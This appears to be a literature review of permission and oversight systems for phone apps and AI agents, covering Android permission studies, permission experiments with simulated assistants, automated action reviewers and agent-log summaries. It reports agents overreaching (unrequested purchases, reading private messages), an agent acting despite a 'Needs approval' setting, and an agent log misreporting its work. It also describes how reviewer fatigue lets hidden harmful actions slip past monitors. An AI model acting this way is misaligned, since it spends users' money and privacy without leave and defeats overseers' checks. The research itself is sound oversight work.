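Felt and colleagues recommended cutting the list to a size that people could look up and remember. The text-message question is their best argument, because to conclude that an app cannot send messages, a person has to know that sending them needs its own permission, and nobody remembers 134 permissions well enough for that. With ten, the screen could show the whole list every time and mark the permissions an app lacks. The privacy label that Kelley and colleagues tested similarly listed what a company did not do. None of the Android studies compared a short complete list with a long partial one, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

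Android's prompts, however, mostly shortened the list by grouping several abilities under one name, which has the same drawback as merging "draft" and "send" into one action. Google has since split some groups, moving call history out of the Phone group in 2018 and creating separate permissions for images, video and audio in 2022. But the Settings screen on Android 16 still has one switch for photos and videos, so an owner cannot withdraw access to videos alone.

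Reducing the number of permissions would not fix poor wording. *Making Smartphone Application Permissions Meaningful for the Average User* (2019) argues that permissions should refer to things people can see, such as the websites an app may visit, and not to technical resources. It gives "access SurfaceFlinger" as one example of an incomprehensible permission. Felt and colleagues similarly wanted warnings to describe possible harm, so that "full Internet access" might become "use your data plan". Even developers can find the vocabulary confusing. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), based on interviews with 19 developers and a survey of 309 phone users, reports that some developers requested several permissions because they were unsure what each one covered.

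Plain language may not be enough for people who struggle to read it. Pervez and colleagues played participants spoken summaries in Urdu, and most became more cautious about installing a financial app. The researchers asked how confident people felt but did not test what they had learned, so the result does not quite show that they understood the summaries. Adding pictures made people more cautious still, but the researchers had designed the pictures to be alarming.

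A shorter list also doesn't solve the problem of timing. The installation screen came too early, before people had used the app. A prompt during use comes with more context, but it interrupts what the person is doing. *Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox* (2026), which tracked how 525 Android users in China answered such prompts over two weeks, argues that these interruptions may undermine meaningful consent. Context seems to guide people's answers. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days. Participants were more likely to refuse requests they did not expect and less likely to refuse those that came with an explanation, according to the summary of the results in *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024).

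Some people who understood a permission still had no good alternative to accepting it. On the old installation screen, refusing one permission meant going without the app. Owners can now refuse or withdraw permissions separately. Prange and colleagues observed 132 Android users, most of them young Europeans, over two weeks and found that they mainly withdrew permissions from apps they rarely used, or permissions that an app did not need for its main purpose. They used the choice where they had little to lose. Shortening the list would not reduce what people lose by refusing an app something it really needs.

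Finally, a permission names a kind of access but does not describe what happens to the information afterwards. In *From Neglect to Resignation*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 smartphone users in China up to four times between 2014 and 2023. At first, people saw permissions as things an app needed to do its job. Years later, after seeing advertisements follow them from app to app, they saw the same permissions as ways to build a profile of them. These interviews cannot separate the effect of the permission system from everything else that changed over the decade. But a list of resources, even a short one, would not have shown people in 2014 what companies would later infer from their location.

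### How an agent differs from an app

The most important difference between apps and agents is that an agent chooses its actions as it goes. A developer decides in advance what an app will do with a permission, and the app's purpose gives users a fair idea of what to expect. A general-purpose assistant might use its access to email to answer a landlord in the morning and cancel a subscription in the afternoon. People in Wijesekera and colleagues' study often refused a permission because the app did not need it. With an agent, they would have to judge whether the current task needs the permission, and the answer could change several times a day. A user's first decision about a permission may therefore predict their later decisions even less well for agents than it did for apps, although the phone studies did not test this.

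Reviews would also protect people less with agents than with apps. Felt and colleagues hoped that the minority who understood permissions could warn everyone else, and six of their 25 interviewees had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Such warnings work when an app behaves much the same for all its users. But a reviewer whose agent handled a calendar sensibly may never have tried it on the job that someone else gives it.

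In other respects an agent's owner is better off than a phone user. The owner has usually set the task, so they know something about why the agent is acting. An agent's software can also show the recipient and the message, whereas an Android permission covers only whether an app may send text messages. The phone results are therefore a better guide to permissions that cover a whole kind of action than to prompts for a single payment or email.

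The phone studies also provide more evidence about apps reading data than about apps taking actions. In Wijesekera and colleagues' logs, apps obtained location data about 4,600 times per person per day and sent eight text messages. Agents can make payments, delete files and cancel bookings, and any damage may be immediate and obvious. People might look more carefully at permissions for these actions, or at least understand them more easily than permission to read a phone's identification number.

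Enforcement may be weaker for agents, especially those that can use a browser or the command line. An Android app that lacks permission to send texts has few other ways to send them. But Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps in which one app could reach data such as contacts, location or medical records through the other's loosely protected storage, without asking the phone's owner. An agent that can run any command has many more ways around its permissions, as OpenCode's Plan mode showed, so even a short, clear list could mislead the agent's owner about what it can do.

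## Do a few plain-language permission categories help people limit an AI agent?

Android at least gives every app the same list of permissions. AI agents have no shared list, so what people can allow or forbid depends on the product they use. One possible remedy is to let people set rules for a few consequences they already understand, such as spending money or deleting something. In an experiment with people outside the software industry, such rules let more overreach through than asking about every action did, mostly because people used the rules to put off deciding.

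### Constant prompts or a hidden reviewer

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork desktop agent, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT in chat mode, and ChatGPT in agent mode. They connected a test email account or a folder of files where the product allowed it, set tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under each permission setting.

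The products tended towards one of two extremes. At one extreme, the agent repeatedly asks for the user's approval. ChatGPT's chat mode did this for every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. At the other extreme, software decides and the user has little control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode needed permission to do the same.

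Claude's settings looked like the first extreme but sometimes worked like the second. Users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". When creating drafts was set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the action marked as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. They infer that a language model sometimes decides in the user's place, though they could not inspect the software. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a user who reads "Needs approval" will expect a prompt before every such action and will take the absence of prompts to mean that the agent has done nothing.

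Too many prompts can also lead people to switch them off. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, asked for approval before 15.8 per cent of its actions in one week of command-line sessions. Users approved 97.1 per cent of these requests, and they started 13.4 per cent of sessions with approvals turned off. Nearly all the requests may have been fine, so the high approval rate does not show that users were careless. In November 2026 Kiro added a compromise. The user's own rules apply first, and a language model reviews whatever they don't cover. The model approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user.

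Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that let permissions differ from one user to another. Six let people write rules in ordinary language, which is easy for the user but usually leaves a language model to translate or interpret the rule. Five take no rules from the user and predict suitable ones from the task. Others offer fixed choices like those on a phone, or require the user to write something close to a program. Twelve of the 21 don't rely on a model's judgement when enforcing permissions. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later. The review describes what the systems allow, and the researchers tried the commercial products themselves, so it does not show how well ordinary people understand any of them.

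### What one permission covers

Products that let people set rules in advance divide an agent's actions in different ways. Rentman, a service that businesses use to manage equipment, projects and crew, gives Claude 55 tools. According to Rentman, the user can set each one to run automatically, ask every time or stay blocked. Few people will make 55 decisions carefully. For organisations, Anthropic also sorts a service's tools into types, such as those that only read and those that write or delete, and an administrator can set permissions for a whole type at once. In the Chrome browser, Anthropic lets people grant permission by website. This is a poor guide to an action's consequences, since people can read reviews and place an order on the same website.

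ChatGPT now has options between the two extremes. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users may be able to let it read without asking, or let it carry out "low-risk" actions automatically. OpenAI lists sending an email, deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing sensitive information among the actions that may need more review. Ordinary people would recognise these actions, but the setting ranks them on a single scale of risk, and OpenAI's software decides where each one falls. A user therefore can't use this setting to require approval for purchases but not for emails.

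These levels also do not restrict the agent. OpenAI explains that changing a permission affects only when ChatGPT asks before using access that an app already has. To remove that access, the user has to disconnect the app.

### Eighteen actions in one day

Yan tested a simpler arrangement with four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each category, the user sets a standing rule of "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never", which applies whichever service the agent is using.

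In August 2026 Yan recruited adults in the United States through UserTesting, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and paid each person $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. The analysis covers 113 people. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of a trip. The tasks were to sort out the inbox and calendar in the morning, get to the airport in the afternoon, and finish the travel plans in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested.

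The first group, of 34, had to allow or deny all 18 actions. For the second group, of 44, a language model had compared each action with the user's request before the study began. It had approved eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group, of 35, set four standing rules before the day started, which the assistant then followed. The five actions that fit none of the categories ran automatically. All three groups read the same plain description of each action, including the recipient, the amount or the data involved.

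| | Asked every time | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimates that the rule group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that was asked every time (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This means about 1.4 more unrequested actions got through per person in a single day. The rule group also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

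The assistant completed 94.1 per cent of the required actions in the group asked every time and 96.9 per cent in the model-review group. Completion was also high in the rule group, although "never" rules blocked 11 of its 385 required actions. So the group asked every time stopped about 60 per cent of overreach and 6 per cent of required actions, a gap of 54 points. The rule group was more permissive and also worse at telling overreach from required actions, with a gap of at most 37 points.

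The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40 per cent, but they did not reliably save time on the first day because people needed about half a minute to set them. People with rules spent about 98 seconds each answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for people asked every time, so using the same rules on a second day might save time. Yan expects the saving to grow as the assistant does more.

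People did not notice that the rules protected them less. All three groups reported feeling highly in control. They did not differ reliably in how hard the process felt, how unsure they were of their choices, how well they understood each decision or whether they would use the system.

### Where the overreach got through

Careless rules that let the assistant spend people's money unsupervised explain very little of the result. The 35 people in the rule group set 140 rules, and only ten of those let the assistant act automatically. Another 16 were "never" and 114 were "ask". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

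The assistant attempted 245 acts of overreach in this group, seven for each person. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. Users were prompted to decide on the other 199 and approved 133. In total, 148 took place, 133 of them with the user's explicit approval at the time.

These approvals account for the whole shortfall. People asked every time approved 40 per cent of the overreach they saw, and the rule group approved 67 per cent. If the rule group had approved at the lower rate, it would have blocked about 61 per cent of all overreach, slightly more than the group asked every time. The difference appeared for every one of the seven actions:

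| Overreach action | Approved when asked every time | Approved after model review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
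| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out anyone who had set a "never" rule, because they did not see the prompt. Leaving out the most cautious people would raise the approval rate even if nobody had become more lenient. That cannot explain the overall result, though, because the 39.6 per cent of overreach blocked includes everything those people's rules stopped.

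Yan did not collect people's reasons, so why the rule group approved so much is unknown. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts, is an unlikely explanation, because the people asked every time answered the most prompts and approved the smallest share of overreach. The rule group did not rush either, taking about nine seconds over each prompt compared with about eight. Perhaps people who had set up a rule felt that it was already protecting them, and took the prompt as a sign that it was working.

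Some approvals were probably not mistakes. Most people in every group were content for the assistant to call the airport, and a real user might be grateful. Yan counts the call as overreach because the task did not include it, whether or not the user liked it. The pattern is the same without the airport call. Across the other six actions, people who were asked every time approved 32 per cent of the prompts, compared with 61 per cent in the rule group.

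There is also some evidence that people approved actions they had earlier said they did not want. Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight questions about what an assistant should do, two for each category. In the rule group, 56 of the later prompts for overreach matched an action to which the person had answered "never". People approved 24 of these prompts, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once. They may have had good reasons for changing their minds, but the wording also differed. The earlier question described an assistant looking through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open". The later prompt mentioned only reading recent bank transactions, so the user had to remember that they had not asked for this.

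A consequence category doesn't show whether the user asked for an action. "Spending money" describes both the airport ride and the lounge pass, but the user wanted only the ride. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The practitioners cared whether an action matched their intention and whether they could undo it, as well as whether they had allowed it. A prompt could show the original request beside the proposed action so that the user can compare them without relying on memory, though nobody in Yan's experiment saw such a prompt.

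### When "never" would have cost nothing

Choosing "ask" was sensible in some categories, because a fixed rule would have worked badly there. The table gives the number of required and overreach actions in each category.

| Category | Required actions | Overreach actions | People who chose "ask", of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | 1 | 2 | 31 |
| Send or publish information | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Delete something | 2 | 1 | 29 |
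| Access private information | 0 | 2 | 23 |

Forbidding all spending would have blocked the insurance and the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. Allowing all deletion would have let the assistant delete a promotional email and a duplicate itinerary, but also permanently delete an old work timesheet. Choosing "never" for all four categories would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, along with six of the 11 required actions.

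Private information was different because the assistant never needed to read the user's bank transactions or private messages for its tasks. Choosing "never" would have blocked both attempts to read them without interfering with those tasks. Ten of the 35 people chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask".

Those choices led to 70 attempts to read private information, two per person. The ten "never" rules blocked 20 attempts, and the two "allow" rules let four through. The 23 people with "ask" rules saw 46 prompts and approved 32. In total, 36 of the 70 attempts (51 per cent) succeeded, compared with 35 per cent among people who set no rules and answered every prompt.

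If all 35 had chosen "never" for this category and changed nothing else, the rule group would have blocked 54 per cent of overreach instead of 40, matching the model-review group. That one restriction could have closed most of the gap with the people asked every time, but not all of it, because people in the rule group would still have approved plenty of unrequested spending and publishing.

This is easy to say after seeing the full list of actions, but people setting the rules did not know what the assistant would try. On another day they might want it to look through the bank account for a duplicate payment, and "Ask" would let them approve that. The name of a category also doesn't make clear what it covers. In this study, searching the inbox for trip confirmations did not count as accessing private information, so it ran automatically, although many people would consider their email private.

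Uncertainty about the future is only part of the explanation, because even people with a consistent view were often unwilling to commit to it. In 22 cases, someone in the rule group had answered both earlier questions about a category with "never", or both with "allow", but they turned that answer into a standing rule in only 11 of them. By contrast, when people had answered "ask" twice, they chose "ask" as the rule in 51 of 52 cases.

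Choosing "ask" postpones the decision until the assistant is in the middle of a job, when the user sees one small, plausible request at a time, although a menu that places it between "allow" and "never" makes it look like a cautious compromise. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions they would have to decide on under a rule, with an estimate of how often. Software could also look for a pattern in someone's answers and propose a narrower rule. For instance, after the user approves several messages to the same colleague, it could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, the assistant could give the user a short countdown in which to cancel.

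These ideas are untested. A narrower rule would at least address the main weakness of a broad category, but software could learn such a rule from past answers only if people answer similar requests consistently. Phone owners were often inconsistent when researchers compared their decisions by app and permission alone. The software could also learn the wrong preference. It would infer from the rule group's answers that most people are happy for an assistant to read their private messages.

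### Simpler rules, the same assistant

The experiment used an invented day, so no real money or messages were at stake. People may approve a $25 lounge pass more readily when they don't have to pay for it. This limitation applied to all three groups, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the individual percentages. A single short session also cannot show whether people would revise their rules after a bad experience or forget that they had set them.

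The way people were recruited is a smaller concern. Yan assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited extra people for the rule group alone because it was smaller than the others. In the original random sample of 94, which had only 16 people with rules, the rule group already blocked 25 points less overreach than the group asked every time, so the later recruits did not produce the result.

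People in the rule group decided in advance, decided by category, wrote their own rules and then answered a different selection of prompts. Yan accepts that the experiment compares complete designs and cannot show which of these differences made people more lenient. A version that gave some people ready-made rules would help, as would one that offered only "allow" and "never", so that people had to commit themselves.

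Yan simplified the rules but left the agent's actions unchanged, which is the study's main limitation as evidence on whether a smaller, standardised action space helps. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions in every group, with the same descriptions. The result is evidence against expecting much from four simple rules with an "ask" option, but it is weak evidence about an assistant that has fewer tools, or tools with more uniform effects. The study doesn't test plain language either, because every group had plain-language descriptions.

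Only the 16 "never" rules took actions away from the assistant, and they worked every time. A company could impose the same restriction by default if it shipped a travel assistant without access to bank accounts or private messages. This would have given users less to supervise without making them better at supervising, and on the simulated day it would have prevented two of the seven acts of overreach for every user, including those who would have approved them.

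### Deciding which tools delete things

A rule against deletion works only if the software can identify which tools delete things. In the experiment, a researcher had checked the category of every action beforehand. A real assistant may gain dozens of new tools whenever its owner connects another service, so Yan also built a program that categorises them. It uses a language model to assign each tool to one or more categories based on the tool's name, description and inputs.

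To test the program, Yan drew 120 tools from a pool of 538, and three people independently labelled each one. Yan used 20 of the tools to improve the model's instructions, then tested the final instructions on the other 100. The model chose exactly the same set of categories as the people for 69 per cent of those 100 tools.

Across all 120 tools, including the 20 used for tuning, it got a tool's main category right 90 per cent of the time and the whole set of categories right 72.5 per cent of the time. Searching for telltale words such as "delete" got the main category right for 78.3 per cent of tools and the whole set for 43.3 per cent. Another method used broad levels of access (read, write or administer), similar to those many online services already offer. It got the whole set right for only 16.7 per cent, so such levels are a poor substitute for categories based on consequences.

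The secondary categories matter because they often cover effects the user wouldn't expect, such as the emails that `events_remove` sends to guests. If the model files that tool only under deletion, the assistant will still email six guests after the user has forbidden it to send anything. The model also relies on the developer's description of the tool, so even a perfect model would miss the emails if the description left them out.

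Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools the rule should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the tools it should have let through. Sending the model's least confident answers to the user reduced the first figure to 11 per cent but raised the second to 7 per cent. This safeguard helped so little because the model's confidence was usually high, even when its answer was wrong, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the threshold. Users may also approve a forbidden tool when prompted, given how often people approved overreach in the experiment.

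The program also sometimes put the same tool in different categories on different runs. Yan ran it ten times on each of twenty tools, ten that were hard to classify and ten that were clear. Five of the hard ones changed category between runs, and none of the clear ones did. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to act as a security boundary on its own. The tests used honest descriptions, so a developer who wanted to disguise a tool could presumably make the classifications even less reliable.

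Tools that can do several things are hard to label because the program labels each tool, not each use of it. No single label fits a tool that can run any command, unless the label is so broad that a "never" rule would disable the tool entirely. Standardisation might help, though the experiment did not examine this. If each tool had one effect, the same in every service, people could check its category once, and ordinary software could then enforce the rule without relying on a language model's guess.

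## Do people catch more of an agent's mistakes when there is less to check?

An agent with fewer tools, each with a single effect, would give its supervisor less to check, because fewer of its actions would need permission and each would be easier to understand. Recent studies suggest that having less to check speeds up checking much more than it helps people find mistakes. These studies looked at how people answer permission prompts, how software summarises an agent's work, and when an agent should pause for a person to check it, but none of them changed the agent's tools. Most participants were software testers, students or employees of technology companies, so they were probably better prepared than ordinary people.

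### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with "auto mode" for people on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a language model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment comparing this automatic check with human review.

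Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

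The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught very little that the automatic check missed. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone.

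People also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The software's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not explain how it decided when the dangerous command would appear, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier than the others from the start.

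Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, cutting the number of prompts would still have left most dangerous commands approved in this setting. If all 1,053 testers had stopped dangerous commands at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 and approved about 874.

These figures warrant caution because Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product and used the result to justify a new default. The testers had no real project at stake, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own work. But they knew someone was watching, and they should have been better than ordinary people at recognising a dangerous command.

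The experiment's results also include hit rates but not false-alarm rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the automatic check, gives rates for both false alarms and misses, each measured on a different set of actions. The check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions from sessions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. So the check can distinguish good actions from bad ones, though it misses more bad ones than a careful person might.

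People who were asked about every action in Yan's experiment stopped about 60 per cent of the overreach, so they did much better than Anthropic's testers. But they had plain-language prompts and far more overreach to find, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many routine ones. Either difference could explain much of the gap. Rare mistakes are the more realistic test, because few people would keep using an assistant that overreached every few minutes.

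The wording of prompts also causes trouble outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and concluded that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributed 31 of these to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. A prompt for a tool with one known effect would be much easier to judge.

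In 80 of the reports, the user had switched the prompts off, as some Kiro users did. More people might leave the prompts on if there were fewer of them. Anthropic's experiment could not detect this benefit because it measured only how people answered the prompts they saw.

### What approval rates leave out

Anthropic reports that, in everyday use, people reject 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39 per cent of its plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. These rates don't show whether people check plans more carefully than single actions, or catch more of the mistakes in them, unless we also know how many of the prompts and plans were wrong.

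Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, of which 30 are dangerous. One user rejects exactly those 30. Another rejects 30 harmless commands and approves all the dangerous ones. Both have a rejection rate of 3 per cent, but the first user's hit rate is 100 per cent and the second's is zero.

Plans have the same problem. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, or because reading it reminded them of something they forgot to ask for. The 39 per cent figure shows that people are willing to disagree with an agent when they see its plan, but not that they notice faulty plans. To test that, researchers would have to insert faults into plans, as Anthropic inserted dangerous commands into prompts.

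Approvals are just as hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish a job, and so are poor evidence of what a user would want in future. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code submissions from AI agents to public software projects. It reports that approval rose and scrutiny fell. Fatigue could explain this, but reviewers may also have learned which agents they could trust, or the agents' code may have improved over the seven months of data.

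### When more questions make an agent less safe

If each question uses up some of a person's attention, asking about a harmless action can make them more likely to miss a dangerous one later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. Software gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, lets the low-risk ones run and asks a human reviewer about the rest. The reviewer's reliability depends on how many questions they have already answered:

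r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of questions so far, C is the number the reviewer can answer before tiring, and r(ℓ) is the chance that they stop a dangerous action when asked about it. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action they are asked about in the first 25 questions. That chance then falls by two percentage points with each question, to 80 per cent at the 35th and 60 per cent at the 45th, until it levels off at 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

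To see why more questions can do harm, suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. The software is fairly good at picking out risky actions, and the dangerous ones come up at regular intervals among the questions. Turan's equation then gives these averages:

| Questions asked | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions the reviewer stops | Dangerous actions that get through |
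|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 30 | 8 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The agent is safer when it asks the reviewer 30 questions instead of 10, because the reviewer sees more of the dangerous actions while still fresh. It is less safe at 100 questions than at 30, because the reviewer sees all ten dangerous actions but, being tired, fails to stop nearly half of them.

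Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen because they were hard to classify. With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to ask about 64 per cent of the actions, which let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 per cent when the software asked about every action. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to ask about 72 per cent, which let 22 per cent of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39 per cent when it asked about all of them.

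Turan treats letting the most dangerous kind of action run unchecked as 50 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. With these weights and a perfect reviewer, the best policy for this set of actions is to ask about almost everything. Accounting for fatigue changes that recommendation, so a company that ignores it could choose a policy that looks cautious but makes its product less safe.

An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding a harmful action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, after 50 harmless actions, a policy that asks about 88 per cent of routine actions lets the harmful one through 40 per cent of the time, while a policy that asks about 26 per cent stops it every time. The second policy also begins to fail after about 100 harmless actions.

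No human reviewers took part in this study. A language model scored the actions for risk, and Turan labelled them by hand. Turan also measured how much three reviewers, all language models playing different characters, agreed about which actions were risky. The equation for fatigue is an assumption. Turan acknowledges that the harm from asking too much follows directly from this equation, and proposes a study of real people to find the actual curve.

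As a rough comparison, Anthropic's testers also did worse after many prompts, as the model predicts, but they were far from perfect even at the start. Suppose the reviewer in the example stops 17 per cent of dangerous actions during the first 50 questions and 5 per cent after that. About 8.6 of the ten dangerous actions then get through with 30 questions, and about 8.9 with 100. Asking fewer questions still helps, but hardly enough to matter, because the reviewer misses most dangerous actions even at the start.

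Restricting the agent's tools, by contrast, can prevent dangerous actions without relying on the reviewer. If the agent lacked the tools for five of the ten dangerous actions, and had no other way to carry them out, at most the other five could get through.

### A shorter record of the agent's work

A person can check an agent's work after it has finished, instead of approving each action. The agent's log may be very long, so a good summary might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents. The researchers changed how the screen presented the agent's work, but not what the agent could do.

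In the first study, people used the ordinary version of Magentic-UI, which lists each action with summaries and screenshots. They ran three jobs at once: adding a pizza to a shopping cart, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium job were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them went on to get the right answer.

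The log could also mislead people who read it. During the pizza job, one participant read that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. Clear, standard descriptions of actions therefore help only when the log is accurate.

In the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would not bring guests. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

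| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart showed the agent's process most clearly, but people were worst at catching mistakes with it. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Similarly, in the apartment-price experiments, seeing how a model worked made people worse at catching its large errors. However, each kind of summary was used for a different set of only three jobs, so some of the difference between summaries may come from the jobs.

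The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary display and four with a new one. The new display kept the full log and added a specification, with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside each requirement. Clicking a requirement took people to the relevant part of the log.

People judged 35 of the 48 answers correctly (72.9 per cent) with the ordinary display and 37 (77.1 per cent) with the new one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful effect on accuracy. Their published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came entirely from false alarms (correct answers marked as wrong), which fell from two to none.

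The new display seemed to save time. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Both estimates are uncertain because the study was small, and the time difference is also compatible with no effect.

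The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a green tick. A real product might do better with an independent check, or worse if it used a model that made its own mistakes. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves. Few people would do this for an everyday errand, and it may have reduced the difference between the displays.

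### Taking part while the agent works

An agent can also involve people before the work is finished. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that works in steps and waits for the user after each one. The user can ask why it took a step, correct that step alone, or try an alternative and compare the results.

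Pista depends on dividing work into steps of a sensible size. In an early trial with eight people, many small steps felt tedious, and steps that bundled too much were hard to check. Pista therefore stops when it changes data or calculations, or when it makes a choice that affects later work. If one formula fills 500 cells, Pista shows the formula once, with an explanation, so the user doesn't have to inspect 500 results. The capability descriptions in the Zelda experiment worked on the same principle.

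Sixteen people then did one financial task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and summarised them afterwards. Twelve were graduate students, four worked in financial analytics, and all had used Excel before. Sabouri and colleagues measured what people achieved and how well they could explain the agent's work.

| Average per session | Pista | All changes at once |
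|---|---|---|
| Problems found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Share of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Relevant points in explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Only the difference in explanations was statistically significant. Taking part clearly helped people understand what the agent had done, but the evidence that it helped them catch more mistakes is weak. The count of problems includes some that Pista itself pointed out. The researchers also did not plant a known number of errors, so we can't tell what share of the errors people caught.

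Participants trusted Pista more, often because they could inspect each step. That trust is reasonable if they do inspect the steps, but one participant said that trusting Pista more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The study was too small to show whether such trust led people to miss more errors.

Stopping after every step also takes time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent should stop for the user to check its work. They first watched eight people use existing agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. When people saw a wrong result, they typically looked back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

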